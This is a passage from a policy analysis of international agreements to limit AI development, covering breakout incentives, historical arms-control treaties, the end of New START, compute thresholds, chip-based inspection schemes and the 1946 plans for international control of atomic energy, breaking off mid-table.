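Rivals that expect to deal with each other for years can sometimes enforce restraint by threatening to retaliate. This works only if the victim of a violation can still retaliate. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that this will be true of transformative AI, which they compare to the first nuclear weapons in a world where no one else has any.

Repeating the earlier game between two developers can illustrate the problem. The invented payoffs are still *R* = 3 for mutual restraint, *P* = 1 for mutual racing and *T* = 5 for racing against a restrained rival. Each player holds back until the other violates the agreement, and then races forever. The discount factor, *d*, measures how much the players value future payoffs. At *d* = 0.8, a payoff in the next round is worth 80 per cent of the same payoff now.

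Let *q* be the chance that a single violation ends all retaliation, so that the violator continues to receive 5 in every later round. Permanent restraint is worth *R* / (1 − *d*). A violation is worth *T* now, followed in each later round by *P* with probability 1 − *q* or *T* with probability *q*. Its total value is therefore

*T* + *d* × [(1 − *q*)*P* + *qT*] / (1 − *d*).

Restraint is at least as good as a violation when

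*d* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / [(1 − *q*)(*T* − *P*)].

With *d* at 0.8, permanent restraint is worth 15. The table compares this with the value of a violation.

| Chance that one violation ends retaliation (*q*) | Lowest discount factor that sustains restraint | Value of a violation at *d* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 17 |

At *q* = 0.5, any state that values the future even slightly less than the present would do better to violate the agreement. Nobody knows the real payoffs or value of *q* for AI, so the table shows only how quickly reciprocity can weaken as *q* rises. Verification helps by lowering *q*. If other states can discover and stop every violation before breakout, *q* is zero and ordinary retaliation works.

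The superpowers' nuclear agreements were close to this favourable case, since either side could still have retaliated after a violation.

### Have great powers ever accepted such limits?

Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear example of great powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no military substitute. Eight sets of limits that bound, or were meant to bind, great powers can be used to test this finding.

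| Treaty | What it limited | How the parties could check | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Total tonnage, size and guns of large warships | Espionage and press reports | Smaller warships, submarines, aircraft |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Placing nuclear weapons in orbit | National technical means (a state's own satellites and other sensors) | Missiles on land and in submarines |
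| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Development, production and stockpiling | No verification provisions | Nuclear weapons |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | National technical means | More offensive missiles |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Land-based intermediate-range missiles | National technical means and, until 2001, inspections | Missiles on ships and aircraft |
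| START I, 1991, and New START, 2010 | Deployed long-range nuclear weapons | National technical means, exchanges of data, inspections | Shorter-range and stored weapons |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Development, production, stockpiling and use | Declarations and international inspections | Nuclear and conventional weapons |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 (not in force) | All nuclear test explosions | A global network of sensors, plus inspections once in force | Existing warhead designs, computer simulation |

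Several of these agreements required states to give up little. British analysts thought biological weapons would add a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb". The superpowers had largely given up on putting weapons in space by the time they signed the Outer Space Treaty, which restricted only deployment.

The ABM Treaty supports Emery-Xu and colleagues' argument less than they suggest. It limited deployment, as they say, but Article V also banned developing or testing missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. American negotiators understood this ban to begin with field tests, because satellites could not see into laboratories. The superpowers therefore restricted the part of development that outsiders could observe. But missile defence did not work well at the time, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002,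 when the technology looked more promising.

The Chemical Weapons Convention went further, binding all five great powers that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states, banning development and subjecting civilian factories to inspection. Vaynman and Volpe explain that chemical weapons had a narrow military role while the chemical industry was spread throughout the economy, so most of the pressure to restrict inspections came from companies protecting trade secrets. Inspectors watched Russia finish destroying its declared stocks in 2017 and the United States in 2023. The convention did not eliminate every chemical weapon. In 2018 somebody used a nerve agent in Salisbury, England, an attack that Britain blamed on Russia. Still, the convention disproves the general claim that great powers never accept verified limits on development, and it fits the narrower claim only because these powers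 had better weapons.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the strongest counterexample to the claim. Emery-Xu and colleagues include it in their appendix but leave it out of their discussion of precedents. The battleship was still the main measure of naval power, and the treaty prevented navies from developing larger classes by limiting the size of ships and the calibre of their guns. It had no inspections. Coe and Vaynman explain that it didn't need them, because battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could easily detect them. The limits, extended by another treaty in 1930, held until the mid-1930s, although the navies continued to spend on other weapons. A defender of the claim could reply that submarines and aircraft were substitutes, but few admirals in 1922 thought they could replace a battleship.

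Test bans also affect development, because countries use test explosions to find out whether new warhead designs work. The 1963 treaty, which is missing from Emery-Xu and colleagues' appendix, banned tests everywhere except underground. It slowed development very little because the superpowers tested underground instead. The comprehensive ban of 1996 would restrict development more, but it came after the superpowers had tested many designs, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it. The great powers stopped their regular testing in the 1990s anyway. In February 2026 American officials accused China of testing in secret, which China denied, according to KSAT's *Russia and US discussed nuclear arms and agreed talks need to start* (2026). The accusation is difficult for outsiders to settle because a small explosion can be hard to detect from abroad.

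The appendix also understates how much inspection great powers have accepted. It lists only national technical means for START I and New START, although both treaties allowed on-site inspections, up to 18 a year for each side under New START. The entry for the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe also omits on-site inspections, which Vaynman and Volpe describe as restricted in where and when they could take place. Emery-Xu and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that major powers have been unwilling to allow invasive monitoring, since these powers have allowed it for mature weapons that inspectors could count.

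The claim is still defensible when narrowed to development, but it depends heavily on the words "substitute" and "powerful". Almost every weapon has a partial substitute, so defenders of the claim can dismiss any counterexample by saying the weapon was dispensable. There have also been few opportunities to test the claim, because great powers have seldom faced a new weapon that was decisive and had no substitute. Nuclear weapons are the only obvious case. One failure in 1946 shows that such an agreement is difficult, but it doesn't show that another attempt would fail.

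### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had restricted each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Governments had already abandoned the INF Treaty, the treaty on conventional forces in Europe and the Open Skies Treaty, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes.

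Verification had failed well before the limits ended. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), inspections stopped in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying he could not admit American inspectors while NATO countries sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Russia also stopped the required data exchanges, though both countries said they were still observing the limits.

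Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Donald Trump wanted a new treaty that included China. Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote that China's arsenal had grown from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads. That is still far below the roughly 4,000 that the United States and Russia each hold, and China refuses to accept limits while it is catching up. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Russia wants Britain and France included too. Neither side was still satisfied with a two-party treaty. Japan left the naval treaties in the 1930s for a related reason: it would no longer accept a smaller fleet than Britain and the United States. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that agreements tend to reflect the balance of power when they are signed and become contested as it shifts.

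The two countries kept some contact. On the day the treaty expired, they agreed to restore high-level talks between their armed forces, which had lapsed in 2021. A day later the Kremlin said both saw the need to begin arms control negotiations quickly, but it ruled out an informal extension of the old limits, as KSAT reported. In July Russia's envoy in Geneva blamed Washington for the treaty's end, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026). By late September the negotiations had still not begun, and Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said they should have started "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

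The United States and Russia each deploy only about 1,700 warheads on long-range missiles and bombers, so either could expand its deployed force by loading warheads from storage. This would be faster than developing a new weapon. It would also be far less dangerous than a breakout that prevented retaliation, because the other side could still launch missiles from its submarines.

According to another Sputnik report, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Reagan and Gorbachev endorsed the same principle in 1985, two years before signing the INF Treaty.

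## Verifying limits on AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect arms control to be difficult for AI because civilian and military versions look alike and both have many uses. Researchers who hope to prove them wrong mostly propose monitoring chips rather than software. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and that many chips fill large buildings and use a lot of electricity. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a language model from Google's DeepMind, sets out a detailed scheme for detecting forbidden training runs based on these requirements. Later researchers have extended the scheme and examined more closely how a determined government might defeat it.

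### What an agreement could limit

Governments could limit what people do with AI, what a model can do, how much compute goes into training it, or how many chips a country owns.

A rule on use targets the harm directly, but inspectors can rarely tell what a model is for. Shavit notes that developers use the same hardware to train models for social benefit and for crime, and that only the code and data differ. To enforce a ban on models for naval targeting, for example, an inspector would have to read the training data and judge the developer's intent. A narrow military model may also need so few chips that inspectors would never notice it.

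A limit on capabilities addresses what governments fear more directly. It might forbid any model that could help someone make a pathogen. But Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, point out that testing is still an immature science and that small changes in a question's wording can alter a model's score. Tests also cover only the dangers somebody has thought of, and they usually come after the developer has built the model.

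Compute and chips are cruder measures of danger, but inspectors can count them. Inspectors can enforce "no training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations" by measuring the compute used, but to enforce "no training for aggressive purposes" they would have to agree on a motive, which the accused state will always dispute. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, favour a limit on compute for this reason, and because it applies before a dangerous system exists. They would use capability tests to adjust the limit. For example, if a new model reached a known level of performance with a third of the compute, the parties could lower the limit.

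A fixed limit also misses some gains in capability. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that developers can transfer abilities from a large model to a smaller one, or improve a finished model with less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train it.

The level at which a limit is set matters as much as its type. Scholefield and colleagues compare proposals by the researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, by Tolga Bilge, by Trager and colleagues, and by the campaign group PauseAI. The last column of the table assumes chips that can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, like Nvidia's H100, and that achieve 40 per cent of that speed in practice.

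| Threshold (operations) | Proposed by | Chips needed to reach it in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>21</sup> | Miotti and Wasil | 1 |
| 10<sup>23</sup> | Bilge | 96 |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | Trager and colleagues | 960 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | PauseAI | 9,600 |

A cautious government may want a lower threshold than inspectors can check. The strictest proposal would cover work that a single chip can finish in a month, and enforcing it would require monitoring small firms and university laboratories. The methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), apply only to activities that use thousands of chips for several months, or roughly 10<sup>25</sup> operations or more.

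### Caps and permits

Under a technology cap, nobody may exceed the ceiling, and each state enforces it domestically. Alternatively, an international inspectorate could decide whether each training run above the ceiling may go ahead. Scholefield and colleagues prefer an inspectorate. In their proposal, a network of national AI safety institutes would audit the model and the developer's security and management, and could pause the work if the risk was unacceptable. Bilge combines the two designs, with one joint laboratory for runs above 10<sup>23</sup> operations and a complete ban above 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

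Permits require inspectors to see more than caps do. To check a cap, inspectors need only establish that nobody exceeded it, but before granting a permit they need to know what the model can do and how well its developer guards it, so they learn far more secrets. Permits let useful work continue, and officials can change their requirements as they learn more, but a great power is unlikely to let foreign officials stop its most important project unless it can do the same to its rivals.

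A cap postpones that argument until the parties have to revise the cap. They would have to do this often, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute a given capability requires. Miotti and Wasil suggest meeting at least once a year. Other researchers want a review every couple of months, which would be very fast for a treaty. Each reduction in the cap would also forbid something previously legal, so the states closest to the old limit would have the most reason to delay.

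### Declaring data centres and chips

The parties to either kind of agreement need to know where the chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting models can do, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of an earlier study. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival.

Baker and colleagues divide verification into several checks. Inspectors must confirm that declared work happened as described, that it complied with the rules, that declared chips did nothing else, and that no large groups of chips went undeclared. A violator can choose whichever check is easiest to defeat. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of false reports about declared chips but only 30 per cent of hidden data centres, a violator would do better to hide a data centre, and the regime's chance of detecting the violation would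 be about 30 per cent.

Each state would first declare where its large groups of chips are, who owns them and what they do. The locations are the less sensitive part. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, even though this made the bases easier to target. Records of what the chips do are much more sensitive, because they include model weights, training data and algorithms. Baker and colleagues would therefore let inspectors test these records by computer without being able to read or copy them.

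Inspectors would then check whether the list of chips was complete. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), the study that MIRI summarised, describes a method that needs almost no new technology, in which inspectors visit each data centre, count the chips and install cameras that would show anyone removing them. Scher and Thiergart advise tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for suspicious buildings, because very few factories make the chips, while a violator could spread them over many sites. A register of chips would help, as would chips that can prove their location.

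Older chips are the main difficulty. Manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands when Shavit wrote in 2023, and governments could not locate many of them. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre chips that year. The first inventory would have to be very accurate, because if inspectors missed 1 per cent of ten million chips, they would leave 100,000 unaccounted for.

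### Checking what declared chips do

An inspector looking at a rack of chips cannot tell whether they are training a model or forecasting the weather. Shavit's answer is to make the chips keep records that their owner cannot easily fake:

1. At random moments, a chip's built-in software copies the part of the model that is in its memory. It then computes a hash, a short code that would almost certainly be different if anyone changed the copy.
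2. The developer stores the copy, along with a transcript of the training run: the data, the settings and the weights at intermediate stages.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, read the stored hashes and look for signs that somebody has tampered with the chip.
4. For each hash, the developer produces the matching transcript. The two sides rerun parts of the training on a computer they both trust. If the results match, the transcript is probably genuine, and it shows how large the run was and what data went into it.

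Inspectors need not examine every chip, because a single incriminating copy exposes the whole run. Suppose a state owns 100,000 chips and uses 314 of them for a year to continue a run past the permitted size. At full speed they could add about 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, a chip in the forbidden run has a 95 per cent chance of saving at least one in any 30-day period. A chip chosen at random therefore exposes the run with probability

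*q* = (314 / 100,000) × 0.95 ≈ 0.003.

To have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one such chip, inspectors must examine enough chips, *n*, that (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup> is no more than 0.1. This gives *n* = log 0.1 / log(1 − *q*), or about 770 chips a year. Inspectors would need to examine only 60 for a run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, because it would use more chips, but more than 24,000 for a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

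Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could catch training runs of 10<sup>25</sup> operations anywhere in a world with ten million faster chips. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. The number of inspectors needed grows in proportion to the number of chips, so a hundred million chips would require more than 2,000. Governments that spend billions on their armed forces could still afford that.

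Making the records trustworthy is harder. The scheme needs special built-in software that chipmakers have not yet developed, and a reliable way to tell AI training from other heavy computing. Until such a method exists, Shavit would exempt some chips from recording, and inspectors could vouch only for the rest.

Other methods observe the chips from outside or restrict what they can do. The readiness judgements in the table come from Baker and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart, and Ansari.

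| Method | What inspectors learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, counts and cameras | Where the chips are, but not what they compute | Usable now if the state grants access |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the chips worked harder than the declared jobs required | Rough measurements now; precise accounting needs research |
| Network taps, which copy a sample of the data passing between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared job | Needs research; the strongest versions need redesigned equipment |
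| Rerunning samples of declared work | Whether the developer really did what it declared | Needs computers that both sides trust and better tests for fakes |
| Signed records from the chip itself | Which code and data the chip used | Commercial versions exist, but a government could probably defeat them |
| Slow links between groups of chips | That a group cannot efficiently join a large training run | Disputed |

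Unlike the other methods, the last would not require inspectors to see any code. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. The slow link could carry a model's written answers but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during training. Scher and Thiergart think small changes to existing technology would probably be enough. Ansari calls limits built into chips speculative and doubts they would remain useful, because researchers keep finding ways to train models with less communication between chips.

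Inspectors could combine these methods by adding up the hours that all the chips could have worked, subtracting the hours they had verified, and checking whether the remainder was enough for a forbidden run. Suppose, as an invented example, that a country declares a million chips and inspectors can account for their work to within 5 per cent. The uncertainty equals the work of 50,000 chips, which could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 58 days. The same percentage error would be harmless in a country with few enough chips, but here it could hide a major violation.

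Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that many of those a treaty would need most are the least developed. Physical inspection is the main exception. Counters built into chips would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread to enough of the world's chips. If work had begun in earnest in spring 2026, they would have been in place between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari estimates that chipmaking will no longer be concentrated enough for governments to impose such features on everyone by about 2032 in the pessimistic case, or 2036 in the optimistic one. These are one author's judgements based on published work, and military laboratories may be further ahead than they admit.

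Governments could start verifying limits before every device is ready. Scher and Thiergart argue that access can often replace technology, since chips that report their own activity are less necessary if a state lets inspectors into its data centres. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, similarly recommends building an incomplete inspection system early, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly once governments want to.

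### Looking for undeclared chips

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods into those that need little or no access to the suspected state, those that need its permission, and those that need special rules for hardware. The methods that need no permission matter most for detecting a hidden data centre.

Satellites can photograph construction and detect heat. A hidden site with 100,000 H100s would need very roughly 140 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment, which is as much as a small city uses. A site with 10,000 would need only a tenth of that and could pass for an ordinary factory. Satellite images also don't show what a data centre computes. Suppliers of transformers, cooling equipment and chips may know more about a site, because the builder has to buy from them.

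People are probably the best source of evidence of secret AI training. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with its Gemini models. A government that wanted to train such a model secretly would have to keep many people quiet, including some who never touch the software, such as electricians. Baker and colleagues suggest paying and protecting informants, and having inspectors meet employees regularly in person so that an employer can't easily isolate a potential whistleblower. Interviews could also expose inconsistencies in a cover story. Governments can introduce these measures quickly because none requires a new device.

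Whistleblowers may not reliably expose a secret AI project, because a state can choose loyal staff, watch them closely and threaten their families. Such a project will also need fewer people as AI systems take over more programming and research. Intelligence agencies might still penetrate it, and they have often alerted the IAEA to nuclear violations. But one agency's evidence may not convince other governments.

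### Resolving doubts

Most alarms raised by inspectors' tests would be false. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from measurements such as power use, on machines whose owners were not trying to evade detection. If inspectors applied a test that accurate to 1,000 groups of chips, one of which was being used to break the rules, they would probably flag that group along with about 50 others that were not. Punishing every suspect would destroy the agreement, but the test would be pointless if inspectors ignored all the alarms.

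Baker and colleagues propose responding to a suspected violation in steps. Inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site, then demand closer monitoring there. If doubts remain, they can require the owner to switch off the chips temporarily, and other governments can impose limited penalties. A violator could drag out the first step long enough to finish its training run, so an agreement would need deadlines, or a rule that the suspect chips be switched off during the investigation.

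Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as financial auditors do. This would discourage stalling, but Iraq obstructed inspectors even after suspending its weapons programmes, to protect Saddam Hussein. A government might likewise refuse to open a data centre because it contained intelligence files. An innocent state would need another way to clear itself, such as letting inspectors measure the building's power supply from outside.

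They would also have to decide whom to blame for a violation. A company might break the rules without its government's knowledge, or a customer might deceive the company that rented it the chips. Baker and colleagues would require data-centre operators and governments to report violations they could reasonably be expected to notice, so a failure to report would suggest complicity.

### How quickly a violator could break out

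The time needed for a secret training run is

*days* = operations / (chips × operations per second × utilisation × 86,400),

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second per chip and 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 hidden chips perform 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. They need 25 million seconds, or 289 days, for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The other columns of the table show what happens if better algorithms achieve the same result with a third or a ninth of the compute.

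| Hidden chips | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | One third as many | One ninth as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 289 days | 96 days | 32 days |
| 30,000 | 96 days | 32 days | 11 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 10 days | 3 days |

An agreement is safest when the discovery time and the response time add up to less than the breakout time. No government has had to find a hidden AI data centre under a treaty, so the nearest evidence comes from nuclear weapons. Iran began secret work on uranium enrichment in about 1985, and an exiled opposition group exposed it in 2002. The Security Council did not receive the case until 2006. In 2025, by contrast, Israel attacked the day after the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance. Governments can evidently respond within a day, but only when they have planned ahead and are willing to use force.

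Suppose intelligence agencies need six months to find hidden chips and governments need another three to stop the violator. They would stop a violator with 10,000 chips about two weeks before its training run finished. A violator with 100,000 chips would finish eight months before they could act. After a threefold improvement in algorithms, the smaller violator would also finish before they could act.

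The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because the violation begins before the training. A state must first divert the chips, build somewhere to put them and connect them, which could take a year or more and gives inspectors their best chance of detecting the violation. After training, it must still turn the model into a military or economic advantage. Nobody knows whether a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations would give a decisive advantage, and it would not if rivals already had better models.

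But a state might also break the agreement using chips that it has declared. It could expel the inspectors and start training the same day. A million declared chips would need less than three days for 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The other parties would know immediately, but no plausible response could arrive in time. The main deterrent would be the threat that rivals could do the same with their own chips, and that threat is credible only if the parties have similar numbers of them. An agreement between unequal powers might therefore have to limit chip stocks as well as training runs, or keep the chips where nobody could seize them quickly.

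### A draft treaty

MIRI's technical governance team, which included Scher and Thiergart, went further in November 2025 with *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the proposed agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superhuman AI until somebody could show how to build it safely. People could keep using existing AI applications.

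The draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, less than half of what Google used for its PaLM model in 2022. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations may proceed under monitoring. A separate limit applies to further training of existing models, because otherwise a violator could start from a powerful model and improve it with little computation.

Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor it. The threshold is this low because of the ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to perform that many, so anyone below the threshold could not easily break the ban alone. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, and the parties could demand inspections of suspicious sites.

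The draft also bans some research, including work on more efficient training methods, because such work would make a fixed ceiling steadily less effective. This ban is probably the hardest part to enforce, because a researcher can test an idea on a few chips or work it out on paper, and governments would have to decide which ideas were dangerous. MIRI has since published a paper on how inspectors might verify restrictions on research.

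States that broke the rules, or stayed outside the agreement and built dangerous AI, would face penalties that could escalate from trade restrictions to sabotage and the destruction of hardware. Any serious ban might need such threats, since tariffs would do little to deter a state that expects to gain a decisive advantage. But the threats are most dangerous where they matter most, against powerful states. Bombing a data centre in China or the United States could start a nuclear war.

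The low ceiling would give others more time to notice a violation than a cap set just above today's best models. If everyone stops at 10<sup>24</sup> operations and the danger begins above 10<sup>26</sup>, a violator has to exceed the limit more than a hundredfold to reach it. But the ceiling would require the leading companies to give up most of what they were planning to build, and Scher and his co-authors accept that governments are not yet willing to impose such a limit. Scholefield and colleagues' permits would require companies to give up less, but would rely on auditors recognising a dangerous model, which testing cannot yet guarantee.

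### Military sites, espionage and untrusted devices

If a treaty exempted military data centres, armed forces could move forbidden work into them, but inspecting them might reveal war plans. Negotiators could compromise by exempting a fixed number of chips. An army with 5,000 exempt chips would need 579 days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but it could still run finished models for its own use. Armed forces will probably want many more than 5,000, and the exemption would have to shrink as algorithms improved. For the chips that inspectors do need to see, Shavit suggests that the owner could remove the parts that store data and send the rest to a neutral site, so no inspector would enter the base.

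Espionage is a problem in civilian data centres as well. Model weights are worth billions, and a thief needs only one copy. An inspection scheme therefore has to prove compliance while protecting each side's most important secrets, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative puts it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a large study led by the initiative's researchers, deliberately makes pessimistic technical and political assumptions about how hard verification will be.

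Baker and colleagues describe one way to protect secrets. The inspectors supply the computers in a sealed facility, so they know the tests run properly. The inspected state controls the room and everything that leaves it. Its model weights and data can go in, but only a very short answer, such as "compliant" or "not compliant", can come out. The INF Treaty's missile sensor worked on the same principle. Britain's AI Security Institute has used related technology to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic. This small trial suggests the idea is practical between friendly parties, but rivals would demand much stronger protection.

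Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make rules on AI credible without exposing the secrets of states or firms. If so, they would ease the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman blame for the rarity of arms control. But these tools create a new problem, because each side has to trust the devices. The inspected state may suspect that a network tap contains a hidden transmitter, and the inspectors may suspect that the state has altered its chips to report false information.

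Commercial computer security is inadequate for verifying a treaty between great powers, because a government could order the chip designer, the factory, the operator and the customer to deceive inspectors together. A bank that rents computers, by contrast, can usually trust the chipmaker even if it doubts the data-centre operator. The existing technology also has a poor record. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 across its own and AMD's systems for confidential computing. Fixing a design flaw might require replacing the chips, and four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

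Separate monitoring devices are easier to trust because they can be much simpler. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on a single open design, watch the devices being made, and take a random sample apart. Ansari adds that the devices need not withstand every attack if attacks leave marks an inspector can find, like a broken seal at a nuclear plant. A government laboratory could alter a few chips fairly easily, but altering thousands would be far too much work. A flaw inserted during design or manufacture is more dangerous because it would spread to every chip. To rule it out, inspectors would need access to chip designs and factories, which their owners guard almost as closely as model weights.

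### Inference and distributed training

Limits on training rest on the assumption that a model's dangerous abilities come mostly from training. Developers can also make a finished model more capable at inference, when it answers a question or carries out a task, by letting it reason for longer or try many solutions. A country could therefore obey the training ceiling and still gain a great deal from its chips. Ansari finds almost no literature on hardware mechanisms for governing inference.

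Chip accounting can help enforce some limits on the use of AI models. A country needs thousands of chips to run millions of copies of a model, and Baker and colleagues designed their checks to cover large-scale use as well as training. Inspectors could therefore enforce, for example, a rule requiring safety tests before developers deploy a model widely. They could do little to stop a small group from running a stolen model on a few machines. Scher and Thiergart suggest reducing that risk by keeping model weights inside closely monitored data centres, but this cannot help once a developer has published the weights.

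Distributed training threatens the count more directly. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. Those models are small compared with the leading developers' models, and nobody knows whether the method can work at that larger scale. If it can, inspectors will no longer be able to rely on finding a few enormous buildings. Ansari thinks large training runs could stop being physically visible within a decade.

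But spreading out the work doesn't reduce the number of chips it requires, so inspectors who track chips from the factory could still notice that 100,000 were missing. More sites also mean more employees, landlords and suppliers who might talk. Baker and colleagues concede that their hardware checks would not work if a violator could use ordinary consumer machines instead of specialised chips, and inspectors would then have to rely on informants.

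## International monopoly, and dominance without agreement

Most schemes for verifying limits on AI leave the chips with states and companies and are designed to check how they are used. An international monopoly would instead give the most dangerous work to one body and forbid it everywhere else. The best-documented attempt to create such a monopoly concerned atomic energy, and it failed within a year of the start of negotiations over the bomb.

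### From Bohr to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report

In 1944, before anyone had tested an atomic bomb, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the American project and start negotiating international control. He hoped for an "open world" in which scientists shared what they knew, so that no country had to guess what another was building. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) notes that his memorandum of July 1944 gave no details of how countries would check on one another or what would happen to existing factories. Roosevelt came away from their meeting mainly wondering whether Bohr was a security risk, although Bohr thought he had made an impression.

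Emery-Xu and colleagues see a resemblance to Bohr's vision in the early years of AI, when researchers shared much of their work openly. They doubt that such openness would be safe if AI led to weapons against which no defence exists.

In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson appointed five consultants to work out a practical plan. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. The others were J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and three business executives. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, now known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) recall that they had expected only to list some alternatives. After seven weeks they agreed unanimously on a single plan.

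The consultants first looked for a system of inspection but concluded that inspection alone could not work. Power stations and bombs need many of the same mines, refineries and reactors, so an inspector would have to judge a government's intentions. Inspectors would also have to know as much as the engineers they were checking, because they could not search for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. The consultants doubted that able scientists would want the job. One plant for enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion (pumping it as a gas through porous barriers) would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank. Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors would be enough for all the world's AI chips, but assumed that the chips would keep accurate records.

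The consultants' main objection was political. If countries could lawfully build up stocks of uranium, each would suspect the others of preparing to make bombs and so have a reason to start a secret programme of its own. The consultants wanted to transfer the dangerous work from individual countries to an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations.

| Only the Authority | States and companies, under licence |
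|---|---|
| Uranium and thorium mines, refineries and stockpiles | Small research reactors |
| Plants that enrich uranium or make plutonium | Reactors that make radioactive materials for research and industry |
| Research on nuclear explosives | Power stations using "denatured" fuel leased from the Authority |

Ownership would make violations easier to recognise. Any uranium mine that did not belong to the Authority would be illegal, so an inspector who found one would not need to ask what it was for. The Authority's engineers would also learn a good deal about national laboratories by visiting them to give advice. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might ask an international court to request access.

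The consultants assumed that some country might seize the Authority's plants on its territory. No UN guard could stop a national army, so they proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among countries in a "strategic balance". A seizure would be an unmistakable warning to the other countries, which could then take over the plants on their own soil and deny the aggressor a lasting advantage. In theory, this worked because a country that seized a plant would still need time to turn its output into weapons.

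The boundary between safe and dangerous work was uncertain. The consultants believed that adding another isotope to nuclear fuel could make it useless for bombs, so that countries could safely run power stations on it. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that denaturing fuel in this way is not technically possible. The consultants did warn that the boundary would move as knowledge advanced, and they wanted the Authority to do its own weapons research so that it would learn of any change first.

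### Baruch's version and the Soviet reply

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American position at the United Nations. Baruch changed the consultants' plan considerably, partly because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work. He opened his presentation on 14 June 1946 by telling delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a rival plan.

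| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mines and refineries** | The Authority owns and runs them | Private industry runs them, and the Authority inspects or licenses them | No international ownership |
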